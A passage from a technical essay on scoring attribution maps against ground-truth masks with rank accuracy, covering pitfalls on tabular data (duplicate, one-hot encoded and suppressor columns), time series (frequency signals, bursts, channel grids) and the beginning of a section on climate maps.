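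She could then train a second network on the same scans, with the letter printed at random so that it carried no information. For the same scan, a faithful method should produce a map centred on the letter for the first network and on the lungs for the second. A method that always highlights the lungs would produce the same map for both, which would be wrong for the first network.

The planted-letter test has several limits. A method that finds a sharp, bright letter may still miss a faint shadow in a lung. If only 70% of the predictions change, the network probably uses the lungs as well, so a mask of the letter alone is incomplete. Healthy scans are also hard to score, because the network's evidence for "healthy" may be that a corner has no letter. Finally, the test uses a different network from the one the researcher wants to explain, which was trained without the planted letter.

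### Checking that the model depends on the object

The opposite approach is to make sure that the network relies on the object before scoring any maps. For pet photographs, a researcher could cut out the animals and paste them onto random backgrounds during training, so that the background no longer predicts the label. She would then check that the trained network's answer stays the same when only the background changes, but changes when a dog replaces a cat on the same background. Arras and colleagues' plain grey floor served a similar purpose.

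If the network passes both tests, a shortcut in the background is much less likely to be the cause of a low score. But a pass rate of 95% is an average, and the network may still have used the background in the photograph that scores badly. Pasting also leaves artificial edges around the animals, which the network could learn to use.

Neither test shows which part of the animal the network needs. A map that highlights the face and scores 0.40 could still be right. To find out, the researcher would have to run the same kind of replacement test on the face and the body separately. This is feasible for cats and dogs, but much harder for a lung infection with no clear boundary, where a pasted patch may not resemble anything in a real scan.

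## What goes wrong on tabular data?

Rank accuracy is calculated the same way on a table as on an image. Suppose a bank's model uses ten columns to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and an explanation method gives each column a relevance value for one applicant. A researcher who has marked two columns as the ground truth can score this attribution map without pooling colour channels or resizing a mask.

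Ground-truth masks are hard to get for tabular data. A person can outline a duck in a photograph, but can't tell which entries matter by looking at an applicant's row, such as 41, 2, 18,500, 0, 3. The relevant columns don't form a region either, because column order is arbitrary. The researcher has to derive the mask from how the data arose or from how the model works, and the two can give different masks.

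### Only three possible scores

When the mask marks two of ten columns, a row can score only 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the 45 pairs of columns that a map could rank highest, 28 contain neither marked column, 16 contain one and 1 contains both. A random map therefore scores 0 about 62% of the time, 0.5 about 36% and 1 about 2%. Its average score is the chance level, K/N = 0.2, which no single row can score.

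A score of 0.5 on one row is weak evidence, since a random ranking scores at least that high 38% of the time. Swapping the columns ranked second and third can change the score by 0.5.

Averaging over many rows doesn't always rule out luck. The gradient of a linear model, for example, ranks the columns in the same order for every row. If the mask is also the same for every row, 1,000 rows give the same score 1,000 times. The standard error is zero, yet a method that used one random order for every row would still have a 2% chance of a perfect average. The researcher needs several tables or several trained models to tell a good method from a lucky one.

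### Two copies of one column

Suppose two of the ten columns hold the same temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. Once both are rescaled to the same mean and spread, they are identical. The model happens to use only the Celsius column. Another model could use only Fahrenheit, or half of each, and make the same prediction on every row.

Both columns are equally good predictors of the label, so a mask based on the data contains both. A mask based on the model contains only Celsius. The choice reverses the ranking of two maps (with ties broken at random):

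| | Mask: Celsius | Mask: both |
|---|---|---|
| All relevance on Celsius | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Relevance split equally | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Shapley values can produce either map. Calculating them requires estimating what the model would predict without a column's value. One option is to fill the gap with values that fit the remaining columns. Celsius can then be inferred from Fahrenheit, and Fahrenheit gets half the credit. The other option is to fill the gap without regard to the remaining columns, which gives Fahrenheit no credit. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, follow earlier work in calling the first option true to the data and the second true to the model. They recommend the second for explaining why a model refused a loan. Either option is defensible, but the mask and the map have to use the same one.

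Exact copies are rare, but strongly correlated columns are common and cause the same problem. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) describes a table in which the labels depend on columns A and B, and columns C and D are correlated with them. A model can be very accurate while relying on C and D. If it does, an attribution map that correctly ranks C and D first scores 0 against a mask of A and B.

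### One variable, many columns

Most models need numbers, so a category such as ticket class is usually one-hot encoded, which means it becomes one column of zeros and ones for each possible value. In the Quantus tutorial for tables, which doesn't compute a localisation score, a model predicts survival on the Titanic from seven variables. Encoding port of embarkation, ticket class and sex turns the seven variables into twelve columns. A table of German credit applicants in Agarwal and colleagues' collection grows from 20 columns to 60.

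Suppose a researcher expects sex and ticket class to matter most in the Titanic dataset. The chance level is 0.29 if the score is computed over variables (two of seven), but 0.42 if it is computed over one-hot encoded columns (five of twelve).

For a man travelling alone in third class, only five columns are not zero: age, fare, port, "third class" and "male". Gradient times input gives the other columns zero relevance because their values are zero. If "male" and "third class" have the largest absolute relevances, the map perfectly matches the researcher's expectation. But age, fare and port take the other three places in the top five, ahead of "female", "first class" and "second class", so the score is 2/5, or 0.40, slightly below chance.

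She can avoid this by pooling the columns of each variable, as one pools colour channels, and scoring the seven variables. The man's map then scores 1. But pooling changes the chance level. If she keeps the largest relevance for each variable, ticket class is more likely than age to rank high by chance, because it has three columns and age has one. A random map then scores about 0.41 on average, not 2/7. She can estimate the correct baseline by shuffling the twelve relevances many times, pooling and scoring after each shuffle, and averaging the scores.

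### A column that cancels noise

A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target, but a model still needs it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal case in which the label is 1 or −1, column x1 contains the label plus noise, and column x2 contains only that noise.

A model that uses only x2 can do no better than chance. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, a model that uses only x1 is right 84% of the time. The model x1 − x2 cancels the noise and is always right.

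Now add eight columns that the model ignores, and rank the columns by the size of their contributions, whatever the sign. Here are two rows with the same label:

| | Noise is 2 | Noise is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 1 |
| Value of x1 | 3 | −1 |
| Value of x2 | 2 | −2 |
| Contribution of x1 | 3 | −1 |
| Contribution of x2 | −2 | 2 |
| Score if the mask is x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score if the mask is x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

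The contributions are exact in both rows, but the narrower mask gives the second row a score of 0. With standard normal noise, x2 outranks x1 in about 31% of rows.

Whether x2 belongs in the mask depends on what the mask is supposed to describe. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, would leave it out, because they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. In their example, a disease is equally common in both sexes, but a blood or other physiological marker used to diagnose it has a different normal level in each. A model can diagnose more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may then wrongly conclude that the disease is related to sex.

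*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) argues instead that the ground truth should contain whatever influences the model's prediction, even if the model shouldn't rely on it. By that definition, sex belongs in the mask in the medical example, because recording the patient's sex incorrectly would change the diagnosis.

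The second answer is the right one for testing whether a map explains the model. A mask of x1 alone tests instead whether a reader can treat the map as a list of features related to the target, which is also useful to know. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that this matters when people use explanations to decide what to change to get a better outcome, because changing a suppressor changes the prediction but not the outcome.

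The two masks also favour different methods. In the 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues let both columns contain noise, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The best possible classifier then weights the columns in the ratio

x2's weight / x1's weight = −c × s1/s2.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5, as in the paper's plots, and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01. The suppressor has slightly more weight than the informative column, so a gradient map ranks it first on every row. Shuffling a column's values and measuring the loss in performance also gives the suppressor some importance. The linear activation pattern gives it none, because it uses the covariance between each column and the model's output. In the simple case above, that output is the label, which doesn't vary with x2.

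The 2021 paper measures the effect on 100 synthetic datasets with 64 features each. Wilming and colleagues drew the features as 8 by 8 images, but the linear classifiers treat them like 64 columns in a table. The signal occupies the upper and lower left, and a distractor occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right is therefore unrelated to the label, but a classifier can use it to cancel noise in the upper left.

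When the signal was strong, the activation pattern and three related methods came close to a perfect area under the ROC curve. LIME stayed near 0.6, and SHAP and LRP did moderately well. But the mask contains only features associated with the label, so the gradient loses points even though it reproduces the classifier's weights exactly. PatternNet, one of the top-scoring methods, produced almost the same map for a single row as for the whole dataset. Its high score is good evidence that it finds the signal in the data, but much weaker evidence that it explains individual predictions.

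The benchmark uses two scores other than rank accuracy, the area under the curve and the precision above a threshold that about 10% of the unrelated features exceed. A model may use only some of the associated features, and rank accuracy penalises a map for leaving out the rest. Wilming and colleagues chose the precision score because such a map shouldn't lose much.

### Different rows, different columns

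One mask may not suit every row, even without duplicates, encoded categories or suppressors. For example, a model might use income to score employed applicants and savings to score retired ones.

One of Liu and colleagues' synthetic designs has this property. With five columns, the label would be a weighted sum of the row's values, with weights 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 if those values add up to a positive number, and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has learned this rule exactly, and a map ranks the columns by their weights in the current row. The top two columns are then the fourth and fifth in the half of the rows with a positive sum, and the first and second in the other half.

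If the researcher uses the fourth and fifth columns as the mask throughout, the map scores 1 on half the rows and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.5, barely above the chance level of 0.4. Combining the two masks gives a four-column mask that leaves out the middle column. The map always ranks that column in its top four, so it scores 0.75 on every row. This is below the chance level of 0.8 and is the lowest score possible with a mask of this size. With a separate mask for each row, the same map would score 1.

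### Tables with a known recipe

Researchers can avoid guessing at masks by generating the table themselves, as Liu and colleagues did in XAI-Bench. They draw the columns from known distributions, usually with the same correlation between every pair, and compute the label with a function they chose. Since they know the distributions, they can calculate exact Shapley values for a trained model, which is impractical on real data.

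XAI-Bench has no mask and no equivalent of rank accuracy. Its closest score is the correlation between a method's relevances and the true Shapley values. For a neural network trained on columns with a correlation of 0.5, SHAP scored 0.81, LIME 0.71 and random numbers 0.00. SHAPR, a version of SHAP designed for correlated columns, scored 0.93. This score is a good test of how accurately a method estimates one type of Shapley value, but it can't show whether that type is the right definition of relevance.

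Another of the benchmark's scores compares each column's relevance with how much the prediction changes when the column's value is replaced with the value expected from the other columns. On linear data, LIME's result fell by as much as 90% when the correlation between columns reached 0.99. Some of that fall may come from the score itself, because when columns are almost copies of one another, the expected value is close to the real one and the replacement hardly changes the prediction.

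Agarwal and colleagues object that a model trained on correlated columns may not use the ones that determine the labels. Their generator produces rows with 20 columns, grouped into ten well-separated clusters. Within a cluster the columns are independent, and each cluster has its own mask, which includes each column with probability 0.25. They argue that the most accurate model must then rely on the columns in each cluster's mask.

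That argument seems incomplete, because each cluster is offset along its own column and a model has to use that column to determine which cluster's rule applies. But the column has only a one in four chance of being in the cluster's mask. When it is outside the mask, a map that gives it relevance may describe the model correctly and still lose points.

*XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each synthetic table with a handcrafted model that has perfect accuracy. The designers know how the model computes its answer, so they don't have to assume that training taught it the intended rule. However, an attribution method may behave differently on a trained network.

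### Scoring against the coefficients of a simple model

A transparent model provides a ground truth for real tables. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Agarwal and colleagues treat the columns with the K largest coefficients as the correct set, and their Feature Agreement score is the fraction of a map's top K columns that belong to it. For a single K, this is the same as rank accuracy, but their published figures combine several values of K.

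These are their results for predicting whether homeowners will repay a line of credit (HELOC) and whether borrowers will get into financial distress (Give Me Some Credit).

| Feature Agreement | HELOC, 23 columns | Give Me Some Credit, 10 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.954 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.124 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.140 |
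| Random | 0.149 | 0.197 |

SHAP scores barely above random numbers on one table and below them on the other. These scores don't show that SHAP fails to explain logistic regression, because the ground truth favors gradient methods. The gradient of a logistic regression is its list of coefficients multiplied by a single number, so a gradient map agrees with the ground truth by construction. Integrated Gradients agrees too, because the benchmark switches off its usual step of multiplying by each column's difference from a baseline. SHAP estimates how much a column's value moved this particular prediction, so a column with a large coefficient gets almost no relevance when its value is close to average. The same disagreement appeared in the two-pixel model at the start, where the pixel with the larger weight made the smaller contribution.

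Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test that didn't use coefficients. They added a little noise to the top-ranked columns and measured how far the prediction moved. The gradient beat SHAP there too, but that test measures sensitivity to small changes, which is what a gradient describes.

The random row doesn't seem to match the paper's description of the calculation. The appendix describes combining the results for every possible K, which would give a random map about 0.52 on the 23 columns of HELOC. The published 0.149 is much closer to the 0.152 expected if K stops at 6, roughly a quarter of the columns. A limit of a quarter also fits the random scores on most of the other tables. A reader who took the description literally would think SHAP's 0.195 was far below chance.

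The gradient also scores 1.000 on the synthetic table with ten clusters. A logistic regression has a single set of coefficients, which couldn't match ten different masks, so the published scores on that table must also compare maps with the coefficients and not with the planted masks.

### A separate answer for each row

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) calculates the ground truth separately for each row. It uses generated tables with 20 columns and three classes, in which only the first five or six columns affect the label. Each class has its own formula, and the label is the class whose formula gives the highest score after a little noise is added. The true relevance of a column is its contribution to the formula of the row's class. The paper's "top-k precision" is the share of a map's top K columns that are among the K with the most true relevance, so it is rank accuracy with a new mask for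 each row.

| Top-k precision | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| Gradient times input | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 |

(The chance levels are K/N, with K equal to the number of columns that affect the label.)

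AGOP-IxG multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the gradients of the training rows, which filters out directions that rarely matter. It then multiplies the result by the input's difference from its average. LIME's narrow lead on the linear task is well within the variation between the four random seeds. Its low scores on the other tasks are not very surprising, since it approximates a curved function with a straight line.

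The masks are probably a large part of why scores are only near 0.5. In the sparse task K is 5, but the formula for one class uses only two columns and the other two formulas use three each, so the remaining places in the mask go to columns tied at zero relevance. A map that ranks the columns in the formula first and the others in random order would average about 0.50 for the two-column class and 0.65 for the other two. The best methods may already be close to that limit. Setting K for each row to the number of columns with non-zero relevance would remove the problem.

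A harder problem is that the network chooses between classes. It may pick the first class because the second one's score is low, and a faithful map could then give relevance to columns in the second formula. Katakam's ground truth counts those columns as irrelevant. He excludes rows that the network gets wrong, but the problem remains because a correct answer also depends on the competing classes.

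Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, writing in September 2026, criticise most earlier benchmarks for tables on two grounds. Many of them define one importance for the whole table, and many define it without reference to the model. Their alternative, which they extend from earlier work on images of synthetic birds, is to remove one component of the input at a time and record the change in the trained model's output:

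importance of a component = output with it − output without it.

Synthetic data makes it possible to remove a component from an input and still have a normal input. Two of the earlier cases can then be settled by checking whether the model's output changes. Removing the unused copy of a column doesn't change the output, so the copy gets zero. Removing a suppressor usually does change it, so the suppressor counts.

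But removing components one at a time can miss features that are redundant with each other. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has either a past default or a current one, and an applicant has both. The model still refuses if either one is removed, so both get an importance of zero, although together they are the only reason for the refusal. If the mask consists of the columns with non-zero importance, this applicant's mask is empty and rank accuracy is undefined.

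## When does a time series have a region to find?

Unlike the columns of a table, the steps of a time series have a fixed order, so a marked region can be meaningful. In a heart recording, for example, a cardiologist can mark where an abnormal beat begins and ends, and a researcher can count how many of the most relevant time steps fall within that interval.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, describe a case close to this ideal. They trained networks to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, from 12-channel recordings. They first reduced each recording to one average heartbeat, which put the beat in the same place every time. Averaging also discards the rhythm, so it wouldn't suit a disease that shows only in the gaps between beats. In one example, the most relevant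 time steps formed a compact region on a part of the wave that cardiologists use for the diagnosis.

Even here the right mask is uncertain. The map indicated that the network relied almost entirely on one channel, but cardiologists also use criteria from others. If the mask marked equally long signs in three channels, a map that faithfully showed the network relying on one of them would score only a little above 0.33.

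### Information with no place in time

Many labels don't depend on a short event at all.

| What separates the classes | Mask over time steps | Where a smaller mask might exist |
|---|---|---|
| A spike or an abnormal heartbeat | The event | Not needed |
| Frequency | The whole series | Frequency bins |
| Trend | The whole series | The slope |
| Variance | The whole series | The variance itself |
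| The delay between two channels | Both channels throughout | The correlation at each possible delay |
| The absence of an event | The gap, or the whole series | A count of events |

A faithful map can have peaks even when the information is spread across the whole series. For example, the usual formula for the slope of a straight line weights each time step by its distance from the middle of the series. A network that learned this formula would have a gradient map with peaks at both ends and zero in the middle. Marking the ends as the region would be correct for this network, but a person looking at the data would have no reason to choose them.

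A different problem arises when the label depends on something missing from the signal. If a heart skips a beat, the researcher can mark the interval where the beat should have been. But if the signal there is flat at zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give the interval no relevance, however much the network depends on it. If the label is "no abnormal beat anywhere", there is no particular interval to mark.

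An experiment by Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues in *Time to Focus* (2022) gives a rough idea of how concentrated the information is in real data. They set every value in a series to zero, then restored the values in order of relevance. For each of twelve explanation methods, they recorded how much of the data they had to restore before the network's predictions matched its original ones on 95 of 100 test series.

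One dataset has 50 time steps and three channels, and a single unusual point can change the label. With the best methods, the network needed 2% of the data, or three values. FordA, which comes from a car subsystem, has one channel and 500 steps, and the network needed 52% of them, or 260 steps, even with the best methods.

A high percentage can also come from a bad map, since LIME needed 90% on the dataset with single unusual points. It's less likely that all twelve methods failed on FordA, but a half-erased series is also an odd input for a network, so the result suggests, but doesn't prove, that FordA has no small region to find.

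### Two sine waves

Suppose every series has 100 time steps and contains one sine wave. The wave completes 5 cycles in class A and 8 in class B, and its starting point varies at random. You can't tell the class from a single value, but you can from any long enough stretch. No stretch is better than another, so the only mask that isn't arbitrary is the whole series. K and N are then both 100, and every map scores 1, including a random one.

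A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2, ..., 50 cycles. Each of these 51 frequencies is called a bin. A class A series has all its strength in bin 5, and a class B series in bin 8.

If the mask consists of those two bins, 5 and 8, then K is 2, N is 51 and the chance level is 0.04. A map that ranks bins 5 and 8 first scores 1, and a map that ranks bins 5 and 20 first scores 0.5. A random map scores 0 about 92% of the time, so the score is now useful for telling a good map from a bad one.

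The network doesn't have to change. Write the series as x(*t*) = Σ w*ₖ*(*t*), where w*ₖ* is the wave in bin *k*, and let g(*t*) be the gradient at time step *t*. Gradient times input then gives

- time step *t* a relevance of g(*t*) × x(*t*);
- bin *k* a relevance of Σ g(*t*) × w*ₖ*(*t*), added up over all time steps.

Both sets of relevances have the same total, because the waves add up to the series. So the same method, applied to the same prediction, gives two maps, only one of which can fail the test.

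The researcher still has to decide which bins to mark. A class A series has no strength in bin 8, and a network that compares bins 5 and 8 uses that absence as evidence, but gradient times input gives bin 8 a relevance of zero. If the map ranks bin 5 first and all the other bins tie, it scores 1 against a mask of bin 5 alone and 0.51 against a mask of both bins.

A spike that lasts one time step is the opposite case from the sine wave. Its time mask covers one step out of 100. Its Fourier transform has the same magnitude in every bin, so a frequency mask would have to cover the whole spectrum, and every map would score 1.

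### Short bursts of a frequency

Turbé and colleagues built a synthetic dataset that lies between these extremes. Each series lasts one second and has six channels of 500 steps, each containing a slow wave. Two randomly chosen channels also contain a 100-step burst of a faster wave, at between 10 and 50 cycles per second. The label depends on whether the two burst frequencies add up to at least 60. Some of the other channels contain square waves as distractions.

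The obvious mask covers the two bursts, which make up 200 of the 3,000 values. But a burst at 50 cycles per second contains ten cycles, and a network might need only a few of them to determine the frequency. Sometimes it doesn't need the second burst at all, because if one burst is at 50, the other is at least 10 and the sum is at least 60. A faithful map that highlighted only the first burst would score about 0.52.

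Frequency bins don't solve this, because such a short burst spreads over a band roughly 10 cycles per second wide. Dividing the series into short windows and transforming each one gives a grid of times and frequencies, but the mask then depends on the window length. Shorter windows locate the burst more precisely in time but less precisely in frequency.

Turbé and colleagues argue that a network may use only part of the planted information, or something outside it. They therefore didn't score their maps against the bursts. Instead, they replaced the most relevant values with noise and measured how far the network's confidence fell, having trained the networks on partly corrupted series so that the noise wouldn't be unfamiliar. For a transformer, Shapley value sampling scored 0.94 and Integrated Gradients 0.93, where higher is better. A random ranking scored 0.41 and Kernel SHAP 0.36. (Shapley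 value sampling and Kernel SHAP are two ways of estimating Shapley values.)

These results are good evidence that the methods differ in how well they find what the network uses, but they don't show how much of what the network uses was inside the bursts.

### Time steps, channels or single cells

A series with several channels forms a grid, with one cell for each channel at each time step. The researcher can mark time steps, channels or individual cells, and each choice gives a different K.

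Suppose a time series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, and an event affects 5 channels for 10 steps. An attribution map gives equal relevance to all 50 channels during those 10 steps, and none at other times. To score time steps or channels, we add up the relevance in each.

| Marked units | N | K | Chance level | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Channels | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
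| Cells | 2,500 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The map shows exactly when the event happened but gives no information about which channels it affected. Scoring cells reveals this failure, which scoring only the time steps would hide, but the score of 0.10 is still five times the chance level because the timing is right.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues found that real maps often fail in this way. They made 70 synthetic datasets of 50 channels by 50 steps. In most, they added 1 to a chosen set of cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained four kinds of network, including recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time, and temporal convolutional networks, which slide filters along it. They applied ten explanation methods to the networks that reached 95% accuracy and measured relevance-weighted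 precision and recall.

The methods generally found the right time steps but gave high relevance to almost every channel at those steps. In many cases their results were close to those of a random map. The type of network mattered more than the explanation method. When Ismail and colleagues treated the same grid as an image and used an ordinary image network, the maps picked out the right cells.

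They also proposed temporal saliency rescaling, a correction that masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map changes, then does the same for the channels at the important steps. Each cell's new relevance is the product of the two results. For gradient maps of a temporal convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.33 to 0.40 on a dataset with a fixed block of informative cells, and from 0.23 to 0.34 on one with a moving block.

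These gains are hard to judge without a random baseline. In the larger version of the block, more than 35% of the cells are informative, so a random ranking would have a precision of at least 0.35. If the figures come from that version, even the corrected map on the fixed block is only slightly better than chance.

The block also contains far more information than a network needs. Suppose the background is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of ten informative cells then has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. A network could use only those ten and ignore the other 865 or more, and a faithful map of it would score about 0.35, barely above chance. Because a network may not need every informative cell, Ismail and colleagues also masked the top-ranked cells and measured the loss of accuracy.

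In some datasets, the class depends on when a block of values appears, not on the values themselves. If the block appears early in one class and late in the other, a network could use only the early window and predict "late" whenever that window is empty. For a series in the late class, a faithful map would then highlight the empty early window and score 0 against the block.

### Planting an event

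*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a Python package that creates series of this kind and includes rank accuracy among its scores. The package adds a background, such as random noise, to a feature that is zero outside a chosen window, and saves the window as the mask. In the paper's demonstration, each series has 100 steps of noise. One class contains a smooth pulse and the other a burst of oscillation, each in a window of 30 steps at a random position, so the chance level is 0.30. The paper doesn't compare explanation methods.

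According to xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, the package scores each channel of each series separately and then averages the scores. In the example with 50 channels, the map ranks the ten correct steps first in each of the five affected channels, so it scores 1 in each. These scores don't compare channels with each other, which is where the map fails. In the other 45 channels, the mask is empty and rank accuracy is undefined, so the average depends on how the code handles them. To test whether a map finds the right channels, a researcher should rank all the cells together.

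A planted window also isn't always the part of the series that matters. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted four kinds of feature in series of 150 steps: a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend. In each of their eight datasets, the two classes had the same kind of feature but differed in either its height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). The pulse is bell-shaped and almost vanishes at the ends of its window, so in a window of 30 steps, only 11 reach half its height. A map that highlighted just those 11 steps would have a rank accuracy of about 0.45.

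Baer and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and explained them with the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. They scored the maps with the area under the precision-recall curve, corrected for chance as in the skill score. They also replaced values in order of relevance and measured the effect on the prediction, to see whether the two tests agreed.

The localisation score and the replacement test mostly favoured different classes. Averaged over networks and methods, the localisation score was higher for the class with the larger or longer feature in seven of the eight datasets, while the replacement test favoured the other class in six. The example below uses occlusion maps for a ResNet and sine waves of different heights.

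| | Smaller wave | Larger wave |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation score | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Replacement test, using zeros | 0.56 | 0.23 |

For individual series, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. A good localisation score therefore barely predicted the result of the replacement test.

Part of the explanation may be that the classes aren't symmetrical. When the features differ only in length, the first 30 steps can look the same in both classes. The shorter feature can then be identified only by where it stops, and the evidence for that lies just outside its mask, while the evidence for the longer one lies inside its mask. This would lower the localisation score for the shorter feature, but it doesn't explain why the replacement test so often favoured that class.

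Preprocessing can also put evidence for the class outside the mask. Baer and colleagues standardised the series before training. If they rescaled each series separately to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a level shift would change the background as well. With a shift of height 2, the background would average about −0.31 when the shift lasts 30 steps and −0.57 when it lasts 60, so a network could recognise the class from steps outside the mask.

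In the 2026 paper, Baer warns about this kind of shortcut, in which systematic differences in the signal's statistics reveal the class. The package's demonstration also standardises the series, so anyone who copies it should check whether a network can predict the class from the background alone.

### Edges, and the moment after an event

The level shifts had some of the lowest localisation scores. For the longer shift, Integrated Gradients scored −0.10 with both networks, which is slightly worse than chance. Baer and colleagues think the maps concentrated on the points where the level changes. This is plausible for convolutional networks, whose filters can respond to differences between neighbouring values. The standardised background could have contributed too.

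Suppose a shift lasts 60 of 150 steps, and a map highlights the five steps on either side of each edge. Half of those 20 steps are inside the mask. If the remaining 40 of the top 60 places are filled at random, the expected score is 0.42, against a chance level of 0.40. Yet this map is entirely correct if the network detects the shift by its edges. It would score 1 if the mask covered only those 20 steps, but the researcher would have to know beforehand that the network used the edges.

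A map may also peak just after an event. To tell that an event was short, a network needs the part of the signal where it returns to normal. A longer pause than usual often follows a premature heartbeat, and a network could use that pause to recognise the beat. In both cases the relevance after the event is correct, but scoring against a tight mask counts it as a miss.

The delay can also be a fault in the map. In a recurrent network, the gradient can shrink as it passes back to earlier steps, which leaves too much relevance on the later ones. The position of the peak doesn't show whether the map has this fault or the network really uses the pause. One way to check is to change the signal just after the event and see whether the prediction changes.

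Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, designed a localisation score that can give more weight to the front, middle or back of a marked interval. They tested nine explanation methods on motion-sensor recordings from an electric screwdriver, using a network called U-Time that labelled the activity at every time step and was right 83% of the time.

The relevance tended to lie in the middle of the labelled intervals, and in one example it faded before the interval ended. Löffler and colleagues suspect that the annotators marked longer intervals than necessary. If so, a low score was partly due to the overlong mask. But the network may have needed only the middle of each activity, so the maps alone aren't enough reason to shorten the labels.

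Grad-CAM had by far the best localisation score. Its maps are smooth and broad, which helps with this score. Löffler and colleagues count a step as relevant if its relevance exceeds a set fraction of the map's maximum, and measure how much of the interval those steps cover. Relevance outside the interval doesn't lower the result, so a map that is high everywhere can score very well. Rank accuracy is stricter in this respect because it allows only K steps.

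Löffler and colleagues recommend testing whether a map reflects the network before using its localisation score, since an unfaithful map can hide a shortcut.

### One average, many series

A method with a mean rank accuracy of 0.66 on a set of heart recordings might score about 0.66 on every patient, or 1 on two thirds of them and almost 0 on the rest. A doctor looking at one patient's map needs to know which of these is the case.

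*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) shows that averages hide such differences, although it measures the fall in the network's confidence rather than rank accuracy. The paper uses a four-channel version of the dataset with the bursts and 20 public datasets. On the synthetic series, corrupting the 15% of values that DeepSHAP (which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values) ranked as most relevant reduced the network's confidence by 66% on average.

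Four series illustrate the variation. In two of them, the top-ranked values clustered in the burst and the confidence fell sharply. In the other two, those values were scattered across the series and the confidence hardly changed. Yet with a transformer on this dataset, DeepSHAP had the best average and the most consistent results of the six methods tested.

Wei and colleagues therefore look at the whole distribution of results. They favour methods for which confidence falls a lot on most series and only a little on a few. They measure this with the distribution's skewness (how lopsided it is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). A high kurtosis can also come from a method that fails on nearly every series, because its distribution is sharply peaked too, as happened with Kernel SHAP in one of their tests.

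A small fall in confidence doesn't always mean that the map is wrong. The network's confidence may be so high that removing the most relevant values barely lowers it, while almost any change to a series close to the boundary between classes may shift it. Wei and colleagues found that calibrating the network, which makes its confidence match its accuracy more closely, made the methods more consistent but left their order unchanged.

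A histogram of each series' rank accuracy would show whether a method fails on some series. When the bursts are planted, the researcher could then check whether the low scores come from series in which one burst was enough to determine the answer.

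## What happens on climate data, which look like images but have no objects?

A world map of temperatures is a grid of numbers, much like a greyscale photograph, so a convolutional network can process it and its attribution map can be shown as a heatmap. Rank accuracy seems to suit climate maps better than a sine wave that fills a whole time series, because a researcher can draw a box around a region such as the North Atlantic. But the researcher has to decide where that region ends, because a warming ocean has no outline, unlike a duck in a photograph.

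### Signals without edges

Suppose a network has to tell which decade a temperature map comes from. Global warming raises temperatures almost everywhere, so the network could rely on the tropics, the Southern Ocean or many regions at once. Neighbouring grid cells also carry nearly the same information, because a warm year in Paris is usually warm in Brussels too. Even distant regions vary together. During El Niño, the eastern tropical Pacific warms, and temperature and rainfall change on other continents.

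Climate data has the same problem as the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns, but with thousands of grid cells that partly duplicate one another. Training may spread the weight across these cells, because many networks are trained with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If two identical cells need a combined weight of 1, putting it all on one cell gives a penalty of 1² = 1, while splitting it evenly gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. With 100 identical cells, an even split gives a penalty of only 0.01. A faithful map of a network that spreads its weight this way will also be spread out, with no compact region at the top of the ranking.

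Correlation also makes it harder to tell whether a score is due to chance, because relevance comes in clumps, as it does on photographs. On a grid of 13,680 cells, the skill score of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.009, but the standard deviation is closer to 0.05 when relevance comes in clumps of 6 by 6 cells.

### Predicting the decade from a map

Bommer and colleagues tested rank accuracy on a task of this kind. Their data came from 40 climate model runs that differed only in the starting state of the atmosphere. Each run covers 1920 to 2080 and gives a yearly map of average air temperature, with 144 cells from west to east and 95 from north to south. The researchers standardised each cell separately by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

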